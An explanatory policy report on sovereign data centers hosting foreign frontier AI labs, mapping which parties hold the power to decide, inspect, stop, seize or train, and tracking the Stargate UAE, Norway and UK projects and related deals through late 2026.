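# Sovereign data centers leased to foreign frontier labs: who controls the computing

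## What it means to host another country's AI lab

A sovereign data center is one that a government or its partners present as serving national control over computing, regardless of who owns or uses the machines. Several states host, or have agreed to host, large ones whose main user is a foreign company, usually an American frontier lab. Frontier labs are the firms that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The best-known projects are Stargate UAE, Stargate Norway and Stargate UK. A leased site is a data center whose capacity goes mainly to a foreign renter, and the host state is the country where it stands.

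What the host state gets for its land and electricity is disputed. In *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) argue that the countries hosting the build-out will shape who controls AI and how people use it, but concede that a host "does not automatically control the models trained there". Both claims can be true, depending on what control means. The question is whether a state that hosts a foreign lab's machines gains any real control over frontier training, or whether that control stays with the lab and the government that licenses the chips.

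### Training, inference and the units

Training a model means using chips to process a very large amount of data and adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Frontier training means the computing behind a new leading model, including large research experiments and the later stages that refine a model after its first long run. Training produces a file of weights, and anyone with a usable copy can run the model elsewhere.

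Inference is running a finished model to answer users. Users notice delay, so companies like to put inference near their customers, while training can happen almost anywhere with enough power. But labs also run models as part of their research, and Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) counts this "inference for research" as frontier development, along with training. A data center announced as an inference site might therefore be used for some of the work that leads to the next model.

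Builders describe a data center's size by its electrical power, in megawatts (MW). A gigawatt, or 1,000 MW, is about the output of a typical nuclear power plant. A figure such as "100 MW" can refer to a whole site or only to the chips inside it, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a public dataset, puts the draw of a whole site at roughly twice that of its chips. By December 2025, OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, had a capacity of more than 200 MW and was running an estimated 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. Phillips-Robins and colleagues call a 100 MW site large, but "no longer frontier-training scale".

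Chips differ too much to compare by number alone, so researchers convert them into H100-equivalents, named after an Nvidia chip. Epoch AI divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them equal about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. This measures peak capacity but not how well the chips work together, which matters a good deal for training.

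### The site from the ground up

A data center first needs land and electricity, and these are what the host state controls most. The state decides whether anyone may build, how soon the site connects to the grid and what tax its owner pays. Officials in the United Arab Emirates can direct state-owned utilities to prioritize AI projects, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, whereas most countries' utilities have to work through queues and grid studies. Once the site is running, the host can inspect it or require the foreign company to take a local partner. The host also has more bargaining power over a firm that has already invested in the country than over one serving it from abroad.

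A developer owns the building, chooses the customer and writes the lease. In *The Landlord Question*, an analysis of Saudi Arabia's plans, Marks assigns the building, the power and the lease to the landlord, and the chips, the models and the customers to the tenant. This division is too simple for most frontier labs, which do not own most of the chips they use. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI rents chips mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Amazon and Google.

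The AI chips, or accelerators, often belong to a third party that is neither the landlord nor the tenant. This owner has more at stake than either of them, because chips and other computing equipment make up about 80 percent of the capital cost, according to Bank of America research cited by Phillips-Robins and colleagues. The owner can sell the chips, move them or pledge them to a lender, subject to its contracts and to export rules. Outside investors sometimes hold a share too, so a bank that was not named when the project was announced may have a claim on the hardware.

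*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025), a review of 775 projects outside the United States, counts a company as an operator if it runs the data center or sells cloud services from it. The operator is often a hyperscaler, one of the largest cloud and internet companies, such as Microsoft or Amazon. Operators control accounts and access, which makes them useful to regulators. According to *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a government could ask them to secure the site, keep records, verify the customer's identity, classify the workload and account for the computing it uses.

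The tenant rents the capacity and decides what runs on it. Deal documents also call the tenant an "offtaker", a term from the energy business. The tenant is typically a frontier lab, or a cloud company that passes the capacity on to one. The tenant brings the training code and data, and its researchers can work from outside the host state.

The chip vendor and the US government also have some control over the computing. The vendor, usually Nvidia, supplies hardware that customers cannot easily replace. A Stanford study reported by CIO Dive found that switching to Intel or AMD would be costly. The chips also fall under US export controls, so shipping them abroad can require a Commerce Department license, often with conditions. Under one American program, described in CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft*, the government approves data center operators in advance if they accept strict compliance measures.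 The government can also withdraw permission, and Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* warns states that depend on foreign technology about this risk.

### Three levels of sovereignty, and the party they leave out

Companies that sell "sovereign" products benefit if a country can call its computing sovereign while controlling only some of these layers. Stanford HAI's *The commercial landscape of AI sovereignty offerings* surveys what Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI sell under that name. It finds that the products increase local control over infrastructure and data, but often shift a country's dependence without ending it. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, prefers the term "partial sovereignty" for controlling some layers and relying on foreigners for others.

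*AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) separates three levels: how much AI computing is located in a country, the nationality of the companies that own the data centers, and the nationality of the vendors that supply the chips. Its census covers nine cloud providers that together hold about 70 percent of the world market: three American (Amazon, Google, Microsoft), three Chinese (Alibaba, Huawei, Tencent) and three European (Exoscale, Hetzner, OVHcloud).

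The researchers counted cloud regions, which are clusters of linked data centers around one location. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that they found 225 regions, and that 132 of these, spread over 33 countries, had AI chips. In 24 of those countries the chips were fit for training, and in the other nine only for inference. Brazil was the only country in South America with AI chips in its cloud regions, and South Africa was the only one in Africa.

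Europe's position in AI computing depends on whether regions are counted by location, provider or chip vendor. The European Union had 27 of the 132 AI regions, one more than the United States and five more than China. But American companies ran 87 of them, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI development*. At least 21 of the EU's 27 regions were therefore run by non-European companies, and at least 61 of the American-run regions were outside the United States. Only the United States and China had their own chip vendors, and American designs accounted for more than 95 percent of the total, according to Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs*.

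These numbers show where chips are on offer, but not how many there are. People interviewed for an earlier count, *Compute North vs. Compute South* by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, said that quantities vary widely between regions and that cloud companies treat them as highly confidential. "Fit for training" is also a low bar. The successor dataset, the OECD's *AI compute*, grades each location by the best chip it offers, and Nvidia's A100, launched in 2020, is enough for the top grade. A location can therefore get that grade with a handful of A100s, though nobody would train a leading model on those today.

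The census has a bigger gap for leased sites. It covers public clouds, where any customer can rent by the hour, but leaves out private clusters, including those that an owner rents whole to another company, such as a data center built for one lab. The October 2023 count found three cloud regions in the UAE and one in Norway, none with the AI chips being counted. A new single-customer site in either country would not necessarily change that result.

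The three levels also leave out the tenant. Lehdonvirta and colleagues had earlier described a supply chain of companies that design, make, deploy and use chips, but the later scheme omits the users. Epoch AI's dataset also omits tenants by design, since it credits rented chips to the cloud company and not to the lab. This matters little in a public cloud region with thousands of customers, but at a site with one customer it leaves out the party that decides what the machines do.

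### Five powers

Adding a fourth level for the tenant's nationality would help, but nationality and legal claims are both only proxies for what a party can do. Richardson and colleagues point out that several governments may claim authority over the same data center, and that whether a claim gives a government control depends on enforcement, the company's cooperation and existing agreements. It is more useful to divide control over frontier training into five powers and ask who holds each.

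1. To decide what the machines train: which model, on what data, for what purpose. A right to forbid certain uses is weaker than this.
2. To inspect the training, in enough detail to check what the lab says about it. An electricity meter shows that the chips are busy. The operator's records show for whom and for how long. Reading the data or the weights may take encryption keys, and S&P Global's *Compute sovereignty* treats the keys as central to who keeps control.
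3. To stop it, by halting a run or closing the site. If the lab has a recent copy of the weights and spare chips elsewhere, it loses time and money but not the model.
4. To take the machines or the model. Chips are heavy property that a court or a police force can seize. Weights are a file, worth little to someone who cannot decrypt it. Marks adds that nobody has settled whose law governs weights that an American lab trains on foreign soil.
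5. To train a model of one's own, which takes reserved capacity, engineers, data and money. Owning the building supplies none of the last three.

### An invented site

In a hypothetical 100 MW data center in Uruguay, a Spanish property company owns the building, a Japanese leasing firm owns the chips, a Dutch cloud company operates them, and a Canadian lab rents the entire facility. Nvidia made the chips, which were exported under a US license. If the site uses a little over two kilowatts per chip, as the Abilene data center does, it holds somewhat under 50,000 chips. If each chip does the work of 2.5 H100s, the site has the computing power of roughly 120,000 H100s.

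| Power | Main holder | What the others can do |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | Canadian lab | Uruguay can ban a use by law, the Dutch operator by contract, the US Commerce Department by license condition |
| Inspect | Canadian lab, which sees everything | The operator sees customer and volume; Uruguay can send inspectors and demand records; the Commerce Department can require reports |
| Stop | No single party | Uruguay can cut the power; the operator can close the account; the Spanish and Japanese owners can act if the lab or operator breaches a contract; the lab can halt its own run |
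| Take | Uruguay for the machines, the lab for the model | The Japanese owner can repossess the chips after a default; an insider at the operator might copy the weights |
| Train one's own | Canadian lab | Uruguay can do so only if the deal reserves capacity for it and it has a team to use it |

Uruguay can stop the computing or seize the hardware, but it has little power to decide what the computing is used for or to train models with it. Its strongest power is cutting off the electricity, which is a blunt measure. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100 MW site with current chips earns nearly $200 million a month when it first reaches full capacity, so a month without power would be a serious loss. But much of that loss would fall on the Dutch and Japanese companies, depending on the contracts, and Uruguay would lose tax revenue and probably its next investor. The Commerce Department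 cannot shut the site down directly, but the site will need new chips within a few years, and those will need the department's permission too.

Real deals seldom keep the layers this separate, and a party that fills two of them holds the powers of both. If the Dutch company bought the chips, it could both lock the lab out and sell the machines to someone else. If a Uruguayan state company owned and ran the chips, Uruguay could see the operator's records without a court order and give the capacity to its own researchers when the lease ran out. It would still lack the Canadian lab's model and the people who know how to train the next one.

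## The deals and what became of them

Stargate, OpenAI's data center program, began in the United States in January 2025, with the cloud company Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank as partners. That May, OpenAI expanded it abroad under the name OpenAI for Countries, which offered to help governments build AI computing capacity in their own countries. OpenAI hoped for ten such partnerships in the first phase. The United Arab Emirates came first, and Norway and the United Kingdom followed within months.

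All three projects had the Stargate name, but OpenAI promised something different in each. In Abu Dhabi it agreed to help run the machines. In Norway it said it would welcome the chance to be a customer, and in Britain it agreed only to explore renting chips. By December 2026, Abu Dhabi was the only site OpenAI still expected to use directly.

### Stargate UAE

On May 15, 2025, during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi, the United States and the UAE announced an agreement for a 5-gigawatt campus covering ten square miles. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the company G42 would build it and several American companies would help operate it. The two governments reserved the computing for American hyperscalers and approved cloud providers.

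Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, Abu Dhabi's main AI company. This makes the data center's landlord hard to distinguish from the host state, whereas in most countries the landlord is a property company with no tie to the government.

A week after the campus announcement, six companies presented Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster within it. Under their joint statement, SoftBank's *Global Tech Alliance Launches Stargate UAE* (2025), G42 builds the cluster, and OpenAI and Oracle operate it. Nvidia supplies its GB300 systems, the successor to the GB200 chips at OpenAI's Abilene site, and Cisco provides networking and security. SoftBank is also a partner, but the statement doesn't specify its role. The companies expected the first 200 MW to go live in 2026.

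OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* states that under the deal the UAE also invests in Stargate sites in the United States. IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE* (2025) reported that G42 would pay for the buildings in Abu Dhabi, but that the partners had finalized only the first 200 MW. That was a fifth of the cluster and 4 percent of the campus.

OpenAI is both tenant and one of the two operators here. The joint statement gives G42 no role in running the machines. Unless a private contract gives it such a role, G42 will not see the operators' records, even though it owns the buildings.

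#### Who owns the chips

The May announcements did not specify who would buy the chips. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, an entry in its directory of large data centers, lists OpenAI as the user and "G42 (likely)" as the chip owner. The best public evidence is the export licenses, which are consistent with either G42 or Oracle as the owner.

Oracle's approval came first. In October 2025 the Commerce Department approved several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for American companies with projects in the UAE, including Oracle, but none for G42, according to NDTV's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales For US Projects In UAE* (2025), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. The report does not tie Oracle's chips to Stargate, so Oracle may have wanted some of them for other work in the country. The approval was consistent with what David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, had said about the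 wider agreement, which was that he expected American cloud companies to own and operate the "vast majority" of the advanced chips in the UAE.

G42 got its own license a month later, when the department authorized exports of up to 35,000 GB300 chips to both G42 and Humain, a Saudi company (Hancock, *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk*, 2026). G42 said the decision would speed up Stargate UAE (The National, *US approves export of Nvidia AI chips to UAE and Saudi Arabia*, 2025). This suggests that some of the chips in the cluster would not be Oracle's.

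Judging by the number of chips, the two companies might share the job, or G42 might have needed more licenses later. The first phase in Abu Dhabi is about the size of Abilene, so it should hold about 100,000 chips. G42's 35,000 would fill roughly a third of it. Under the May 2025 agreement, though, Washington planned to approve up to 500,000 chips a year for the UAE, a fifth of them for G42. G42's full share for one year would be 100,000 chips, almost exactly enough to fill the two buildings. Washington also relaxed its restrictions on the UAE in July 2026, so G42 may have bought many more chips since its first license.

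Epoch AI puts the capital cost of the first 200 MW at $7.6 billion. If computing equipment accounts for the usual 80 percent, its owner holds about $6 billion of hardware. If Oracle owns the equipment, G42 is an ordinary landlord, with an American company between it and the machines. If G42 owns it, a company controlled by the national security adviser has both the building and the equipment inside it, while two American companies hold the login credentials.

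#### Progress by December 2026

Crews began clearing land for the first two buildings in June 2025. By December, more than 5,000 people were working on the site and had poured over 100,000 cubic meters of concrete. Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who runs Abu Dhabi's sovereign investor Mubadala, gave those numbers at a conference and promised that the first 200 MW would be ready in the third quarter of 2026, according to The National's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025).

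The third quarter passed without an opening. In September, Reuters reported that the UAE expected to build the first gigawatt of the 5-gigawatt campus at the planned site, but would probably spread the rest around the country after Iranian attacks on the Gulf. The report, published in The Straits Times as *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), put the cost of the first gigawatt at $30 billion. G42 told Reuters that work was going as planned.

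In early December Khazna Data Centers, the G42 company that develops the site, announced that it had finished both buildings. According to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*, the company was starting to mobilize for the next phase and the facility was entering commissioning, when power, cooling and other systems are tested before a data center goes into service. Nagraj (2026), in *UAE–US AI Campus*, also reported both buildings complete. Khazna's announcement is good evidence that the buildings exist, but not that any chips are running in them.

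Epoch AI's entry, last updated on November 18, lists the site's current capacity as 0 MW. That figure is less reliable than it looks, because the newest satellite image behind it was a year old. But Epoch AI's projection that the two buildings would be ready in December 2026 was about right. It based that date partly on a similar Khazna data center in Ajman, another emirate, which was running more than a year late.

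OpenAI already uses chips in the UAE. In November 2026 Abu Dhabi's government was piloting a system that uses OpenAI's models to check permit applications against its regulations, starting with food imports. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments*, reports that the models run on GPUs in data centers inside the country, through what OpenAI calls its local inference service. Khazna had not yet announced that the Stargate buildings were complete, so the models were probably running in an older data center.

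The full gigawatt looks likely to be finished later than published estimates suggest. Epoch AI's median completion date is January 2028. It expects about two million H100-equivalents by then, at a cost of $37.9 billion, a quarter more than the Reuters figure. The first two buildings took about 18 months to build from bare ground. If Khazna starts the remaining buildings in early 2027 and builds at the same speed, none will be ready before mid-2028.

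### Stargate Norway

Norway's project was a deal among companies from the start. OpenAI, Nscale and Aker announced it together on July 31, 2025. Nscale is a young London-based "neocloud", the industry's term for a company that builds data centers, fills them with AI chips and rents the chips out. Aker is a Norwegian industrial investment company founded in 1841, and its chairman, Kjell Inge Røkke, controls a majority of it. The three companies chose Kvandal, just outside the Arctic town of Narvik, where electricity is cheap because hydropower is plentiful and the grid can carry little of it elsewhere.

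OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate Norway* gave the planned capacity as 230 MW, with an ambition to add another 290 MW, and set a target of 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026. Nscale would design and build the site, and a 50/50 joint venture between Nscale and Aker would own it.

The commitments behind these numbers were much smaller. The two owners had committed about $1 billion for a first phase of 20 MW, less than a tenth of the headline capacity, and would build the rest "as customer contracts are secured" (Nscale, 2025). In both announcements, OpenAI "welcomes the opportunity to be an initial offtaker" and may take more later. In the energy business, an offtaker normally signs for a volume and a price before anyone builds the plant. OpenAI had let the project use its name but had not signed a contract, and Nscale still had to find someone to pay for the chips.

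#### Microsoft takes the capacity

Microsoft first committed $6.2 billion at the data center in Narvik, Norway. In April 2026, it agreed to take more than 30,000 additional chips from Nvidia's Rubin generation, the successor to Blackwell, for delivery in 2027, Nscale (2026) announced. OpenAI had been in talks for capacity at the site but never concluded an agreement, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026).

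"We are moving ahead with our plans in Norway," an OpenAI spokesperson said in ITPro's *Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?*, adding that the company would get its Norwegian computing through Microsoft, as it already did elsewhere. Nobody had mentioned Microsoft when the project launched nine months earlier, and ITPro noted that the Stargate Norway name seemed to have been dropped.

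OpenAI may well end up using chips in Narvik, but as a customer of the tenant, Microsoft. OpenAI's statement is about the future, and the Rubin chips will not arrive before 2027, so it does not establish that OpenAI was running anything there in December 2026. The Norwegian technology press has been slow to drop the original story. *Signerte kontrakt for utvidelse av datasenteret i Narvik* (Fenstad, 2026) still called OpenAI the site's customer in September. Bloomberg's account and OpenAI's own words are better evidence, and both identify Microsoft as the leaseholder.

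Microsoft's position between Nscale and OpenAI affects who can see and decide what the machines do. Nscale's contract is with Microsoft, so Nscale should be able to see how much Microsoft uses, but may not be able to tell OpenAI's work from that of Microsoft's other customers or Microsoft's own. Microsoft can choose how much of the Norwegian capacity to pass on. A Norwegian official who wanted to know whether OpenAI was training a model in Narvik would ask Microsoft first.

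#### New owners and a later date

The ownership also changed. Aker, a Norwegian company, was to own half of this site through a joint venture with Nscale, a London company with sites in several countries. In March 2026 the two announced that they would fold the joint venture into Nscale, and Aker became Nscale's largest shareholder. That may be a better investment for Aker, but it gives Aker less direct say over this data center than owning half of it would have.

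In July 2026 Nscale and Nordkraft, a regional energy group, set up a joint venture called Nordscale Operations to manage the facilities at Narvik, according to Telecompaper's *Nscale sets up Narvik data centre management JV*. Managing facilities usually means looking after the power, cooling and building, not running the cloud service.

Construction is well behind the launch plan. Fenstad reports that Hent, the building contractor, now has contracts for three of the buildings, with a combined capacity of 100 MW. Work has started, and Hent plans to finish in 2027. At the originally announced ratio of 100,000 chips to 230 MW, the three buildings would hold about 43,000 chips.

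In late 2026 Nscale had far fewer chips running across all its sites than the 100,000 targeted for Narvik alone. The prospectus for its stock market listing counted about 25,000 active chips at the end of August. ServerNews' *Nscale ввела в эксплуатацию два ЦОД и 25 тыс. ИИ-ускорителей* (2026) reported that a November version raised the count to 50,000, out of 461,000 planned. Those 50,000 were spread over seven sites. Still, doubling the total in eleven weeks is quick, and the shortfall doesn't show that Nscale cannot build.

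### Stargate UK and the Loughton site

The British project was the smallest of the three and the least definite. OpenAI announced it in September 2025, with Nscale supplying the chips. OpenAI would explore taking up to 8,000 chips at first and could scale up to 31,000 over time. At Narvik's planned ratio of power to chips, 8,000 would need about 18 MW and 31,000 about 71 MW, which is still below the scale of frontier training.

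OpenAI paused the project on April 9, 2026, before it had rented anything. A spokesperson cited the regulatory environment and the price of energy in Britain, and the company said it would resume under the "right conditions". It had not announced a restart by early December.

The stated reasons are plausible because industrial electricity in Britain is expensive, but two other events make them look incomplete. Within a week, it emerged that OpenAI would not rent directly from Nscale in Norway either, where energy is notably cheaper, according to ITPro. OpenAI would not say whether similar considerations applied there. ITPro also cites a Bloomberg report that Google was going to rent the capacity OpenAI had left open, at a facility ITPro places in London. Google would face the same electricity market and regulators.

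A likelier explanation is that OpenAI was cutting back on direct leases with Nscale in general, though OpenAI has not confirmed this. Getting capacity through Microsoft lets it avoid a long commitment to a young company whose buildings are not finished. Conditions in Britain may then have determined which project OpenAI stopped and which it kept in a reduced form. If Google did take the space, Britain would still host a foreign frontier lab's machines, but it would have had no part in choosing the lab.

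Microsoft had its own British project with Nscale, a data center at Loughton in Essex, on the edge of London. It was to be Nscale's first in the country, with Microsoft as the anchor tenant, the main customer whose lease makes a building worth financing. Microsoft pulled out in October 2026. DCD's *Microsoft pulls out of delayed Nscale data center in Loughton, Essex* and Røise's *Microsoft trekker seg ut av stor Nscale-avtale* (2026) both link the decision to the site's repeated delays. In early November, Microsoft also turned down an option to more than double the size of another Nscale contract, according to Seglsten's *Microsoft dropper enda en Nscale-kontrakt* (2026).

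These decisions hurt Nscale more than they would a landlord with many customers. EconoTimes' *Nscale's Active Contract Value Trails Contract Total as Norway Site Slips* (2026) reported that Microsoft and Anthropic together accounted for about 85 percent of the value of Nscale's contracts, and that another Norwegian site, at Glomfjord, was six months late. Only $2.6 billion of the $103.4 billion in contracts was active. The rest depends on Nscale finishing its buildings and on two customers still wanting them when it does. A government that hopes to gain influence through a company like Nscale therefore starts from a weak position, because the operator on its territory needs Microsoft far more than Microsoft needs the operator.

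### Saudi Arabia and Portugal

Saudi Arabia has a similar project with a different frontier lab. In November 2025, during Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman's visit to Washington, Elon Musk announced that his AI company xAI would develop a 500 MW data center with Humain, a government-backed AI company that is Saudi Arabia's counterpart to G42. Nvidia would supply the chips.

That week, Humain said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips. Hours later it received the same kind of authorization as G42, for up to 35,000. At Abilene's ratio of chips to power, the 500 MW xAI site would hold around 240,000 chips, so the first license covered about a seventh of the project, even if Humain used every licensed chip there.

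A year after the announcement, Hancock still described the xAI site in the future tense. The more concrete Saudi plan by then was smaller. In October 2026 Humain and Nvidia said they would deploy about 27,000 chips and develop up to 84 MW, about a sixth of the capacity Musk had announced. They planned several phases, with the first starting before the end of the year and the large ones from the middle of 2027. Humain announced this with Nvidia as a separate program, so it does not count as progress on the xAI project.

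The clearest later deal is in Portugal, though it doesn't carry the Stargate label and its announcement names no frontier lab. In May 2026 Nscale agreed to supply Microsoft with more than 66,000 Rubin chips, starting in late 2027, at a site in Sines run by the developer Start Campus. Nscale (2026) said the agreement built on an earlier deployment of over 12,600 Blackwell Ultra chips for Microsoft in the site's first building. It also said it would invest €465 million in a second building of 200 MW and €230 million in shared infrastructure.

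Sines is arranged in layers much like the hypothetical site in Uruguay, with a hyperscaler in place of the lab. Measured in Rubin chips, it is more than twice the size of Microsoft's April order at Narvik. A search for "Stargate" alone would miss Sines, and would also miss that Microsoft, not OpenAI, has become the main foreign tenant in this group of European projects.

The table gives the position of each main project in early December 2026.

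| Site | Owner | Operator | Tenant | Announced size | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE, Abu Dhabi | G42 for the buildings; probably G42 for the chips, possibly Oracle for some or all | OpenAI and Oracle | OpenAI | 1 GW, with the first 200 MW in 2026 | Two buildings for 200 MW finished and in commissioning; no confirmation that chips are running |
| Narvik, formerly Stargate Norway | Nscale, with Aker as its largest shareholder | Nscale; a venture with Nordkraft manages the facilities | Microsoft; OpenAI plans to use some capacity through it | 230 MW and 100,000 chips by the end of 2026 | Three buildings for 100 MW under construction, due in 2027 |
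| Stargate UK | Nscale | Nscale | OpenAI under the original plan; reportedly Google for the vacated capacity | Up to 8,000 chips, scalable to 31,000 | OpenAI's part paused since April 9, 2026 |
| Humain and xAI, Saudi Arabia | Humain and xAI as partners; division unclear | Unclear | xAI | 500 MW | Announced in November 2025; progress unclear |
| Sines, Portugal | Start Campus for the site; Nscale for the chips and a stake in the second building's cost | Nscale | Microsoft | More than 66,000 chips, on top of 12,600 | Deliveries of the larger batch due from late 2027 |

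## The case that hosting gives a state a hold on frontier AI

None of these projects, as announced, lets a host government decide what a frontier lab trains, but the case for hosting doesn't depend on that power. Phillips-Robins and colleagues make the case most fully in a Carnegie paper written for democracies deciding whether to compete for data centers. They argue that a state gains influence over AI because the machines are on its soil. Phillips-Robins advised the US Commerce Secretary until 2025, so he knows the department that licenses the chips.

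### From the building to the model

The case for hosting starts with the three things AI needs, which are talent, data and computing power. Talent takes years to develop, and data is hard to track. A data center starts producing value the day it opens, and officials can see where it is and find out who owns it. Computing power is therefore the most promising way for a government without a frontier lab to gain a hold on frontier AI.

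Once the machines are in the country, the government's ordinary powers over foreign business apply to them. It can tax the operator, control who gets access, insist on a local partner and enforce data residency rules, which require certain data to stay in the country. These powers don't change what a model learns, and most of them affect the operator or the landlord before they affect the lab. But the government can use each power more harshly or more gently, which gives it something to bargain with.

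The trade favors the host more once a company has built there, because the company would then lose its investment as well as its customers if it left. Economists who study mines and oil fields call this the obsolescing bargain, in which the power to dictate terms passes from the investor to the government once the project is built.

Leased sites fit this pattern less well than mines do. The computing equipment, which is most of the cost, usually arrives last and can be shipped out, so perhaps a fifth of the investment cannot be moved. The landlord, rather than the lab, owns most of that fifth. In Abu Dhabi the landlord is the host's own company, G42, which would be left with empty data halls if chip deliveries stopped.

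The host also has some bargaining power before construction, and here the Carnegie argument is stronger. In Carnegie's financial model, a year's delay costs an American data center more than a doubling of its electricity price would. A government that can shorten approvals therefore has something valuable to offer. Phillips-Robins and colleagues recommend faster approval for projects that meet conditions such as clean energy, grid upgrades and tax commitments. A government could also ask for reserved computing capacity or the right to inspect.

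Opposition to data centers in the United States lets a foreign host ask for better terms. Gallup found that 70 percent of Americans oppose an AI data center in their area, according to the Arab Gulf States Institute's analysis *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer*. In polling by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, opposition rose from 49 to 61 percent in four months. If American counties keep turning projects away, labs will have fewer alternatives to a foreign host.

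The most ambitious part of the argument is that host countries would help set the rules for the models themselves, including which safety tests a model must pass, what values it contains and which uses are allowed. Phillips-Robins and colleagues give the "first claim" on writing those rules to the countries where the developers are based, but they expect the countries that supply the infrastructure to have "a substantial say" too. They presumably think a lab would accept a testing requirement rather than abandon a working site.

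This step is the least supported. The argument includes no example of a host that has won such a say, and a state can also get one without hosting. The European Union has less than 5 percent of the world's high-performance AI computing, yet its AI Act sets rules for models sold in Europe, wherever they were trained. Its influence comes from the customers it has to offer. Hosting could add to that influence, particularly for a small country whose market no lab would miss, but only if the host is willing to risk losing the site.

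Other benefits in the Carnegie paper don't depend on influencing the lab. A country cannot stockpile AI services as it can grain or fuel, so one that relies on foreign data centers may lose access in a crisis. Even a provider that isn't hostile might have too little capacity for every government that wants it. Hosting also gives a state something to tax if automation shifts income from wages to company profits. These are good reasons to want a data center, but they also apply to one that never trains a frontier model.

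### The comparison with oil

Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare hosts to the members of OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel. They argue that a country or coordinated bloc with a meaningful share of the world's AI computing could gain similar power. They think even a single-digit percentage would probably be enough to "inflict real costs" if the host could credibly take it offline. Small shares can matter when supply is short. The Arab oil embargo of 1973–74 removed a single-digit share of world output, and the price of oil roughly quadrupled within months.

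Few hosts are likely to reach even that share. In 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters and China had 14 percent, leaving roughly a tenth for everyone else. Epoch AI expects AI data centers to draw more than 100 GW worldwide by 2030. The UAE's 5 GW campus, if fully built, would account for a little under 5 percent of that. Stargate UAE would account for under 1 percent, and Narvik, at its originally announced 230 MW, would account for about 0.2 percent.

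A site can matter more to its tenant than its share of the world's computing suggests. According to AGSI, OpenAI has announced plans with Nvidia and Broadcom for about 20 GW of chips, and the full gigawatt in Abu Dhabi equals a twentieth of that. Losing it would hurt OpenAI, especially in the middle of a large training run, but the company would still have most of its computing.

The comparison with oil is weaker still because chips lose value as they age. Unused computing time cannot be sold later, whereas an exporter that cuts oil production can still sell the same barrels. The Carnegie model assumes that owners replace chips every four years, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that a site's monthly revenue could drop by well over half before then. A host's threat therefore weakens each year unless new chips arrive. Obtaining American chips can require Washington's permission, while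 an oil exporter needs no license from its customers' government to keep its reserves.

Tenants can also rebuild elsewhere, whereas an oil importer cannot create an oil field at home. The paper estimates that a large data center in the United States takes about 24 months from approval to first operation. A host that shut down a site would therefore have leverage over the lab for about two years, or less if the lab had spare capacity. It could probably do this only once, because other tenants would take note. Even temporary leverage matters, though, because a leading AI model can fall behind within months.

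Another difference is that OPEC governments mostly sell oil their own companies pump, whereas the host of a leased site would be withholding someone else's machines and has no model of its own to sell instead. The UAE comes closest to an oil exporter's position, since G42 owns the buildings and probably some of the chips.

A host state might be better compared to a country with a gas pipeline running across it. The country can close the valve, and everyone downstream has to take that seriously. But it doesn't own the gas, and if it closes the valve, it loses the transit fees and the shippers start planning a route around it.

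Hosts also don't coordinate the way OPEC members try to. Norway, Britain and the Gulf states are competing for the same few tenants, which weakens the conditions they can impose. The coalition in the Carnegie proposal would not fix this, because the United States would lead it. A bloc led by the labs' home government is unlikely to threaten the labs with a shutdown, though it could make joint rules on safety testing and transparency.

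### Hosting as a national gain

OpenAI offers governments a more modest version of the same idea. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said "Infrastructure is destiny" on a panel in Malaysia in May 2025, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI repeated the phrase in *Ideas to Power Democratic AI* (2025) and credited the insight to the countries asking for its help.

OpenAI (2025) launched its program for countries with an offer to help build data centers that would "support the sovereignty of a country's data". It also offered a ChatGPT adapted to the local language and culture, and a joint fund for start-ups. In return, partner countries would invest in Stargate, and so in what OpenAI called "continued US-led AI leadership". For the UAE, OpenAI added nationwide access to ChatGPT. The British project was to serve specialist uses "where jurisdiction matters", which OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate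 UK* (2025) listed as critical public services, finance, research and national security.

All these benefits come from running finished models and keeping data in the country, and they could be worth a great deal to a hospital or a ministry. But OpenAI does not offer its hosts a say in how it trains or tests its next model, so a government could receive everything in the offer and still lack the influence that the Carnegie paper describes.

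G42 has been fairly frank about the limits. Its technology chief, Kiril Evtimov, shared the stage with Kwon in Malaysia and recommended open-source models for some government services where the alternatives cost too much. Fortune quotes him as saying, "Technically, this is probably as sovereign as it will get."

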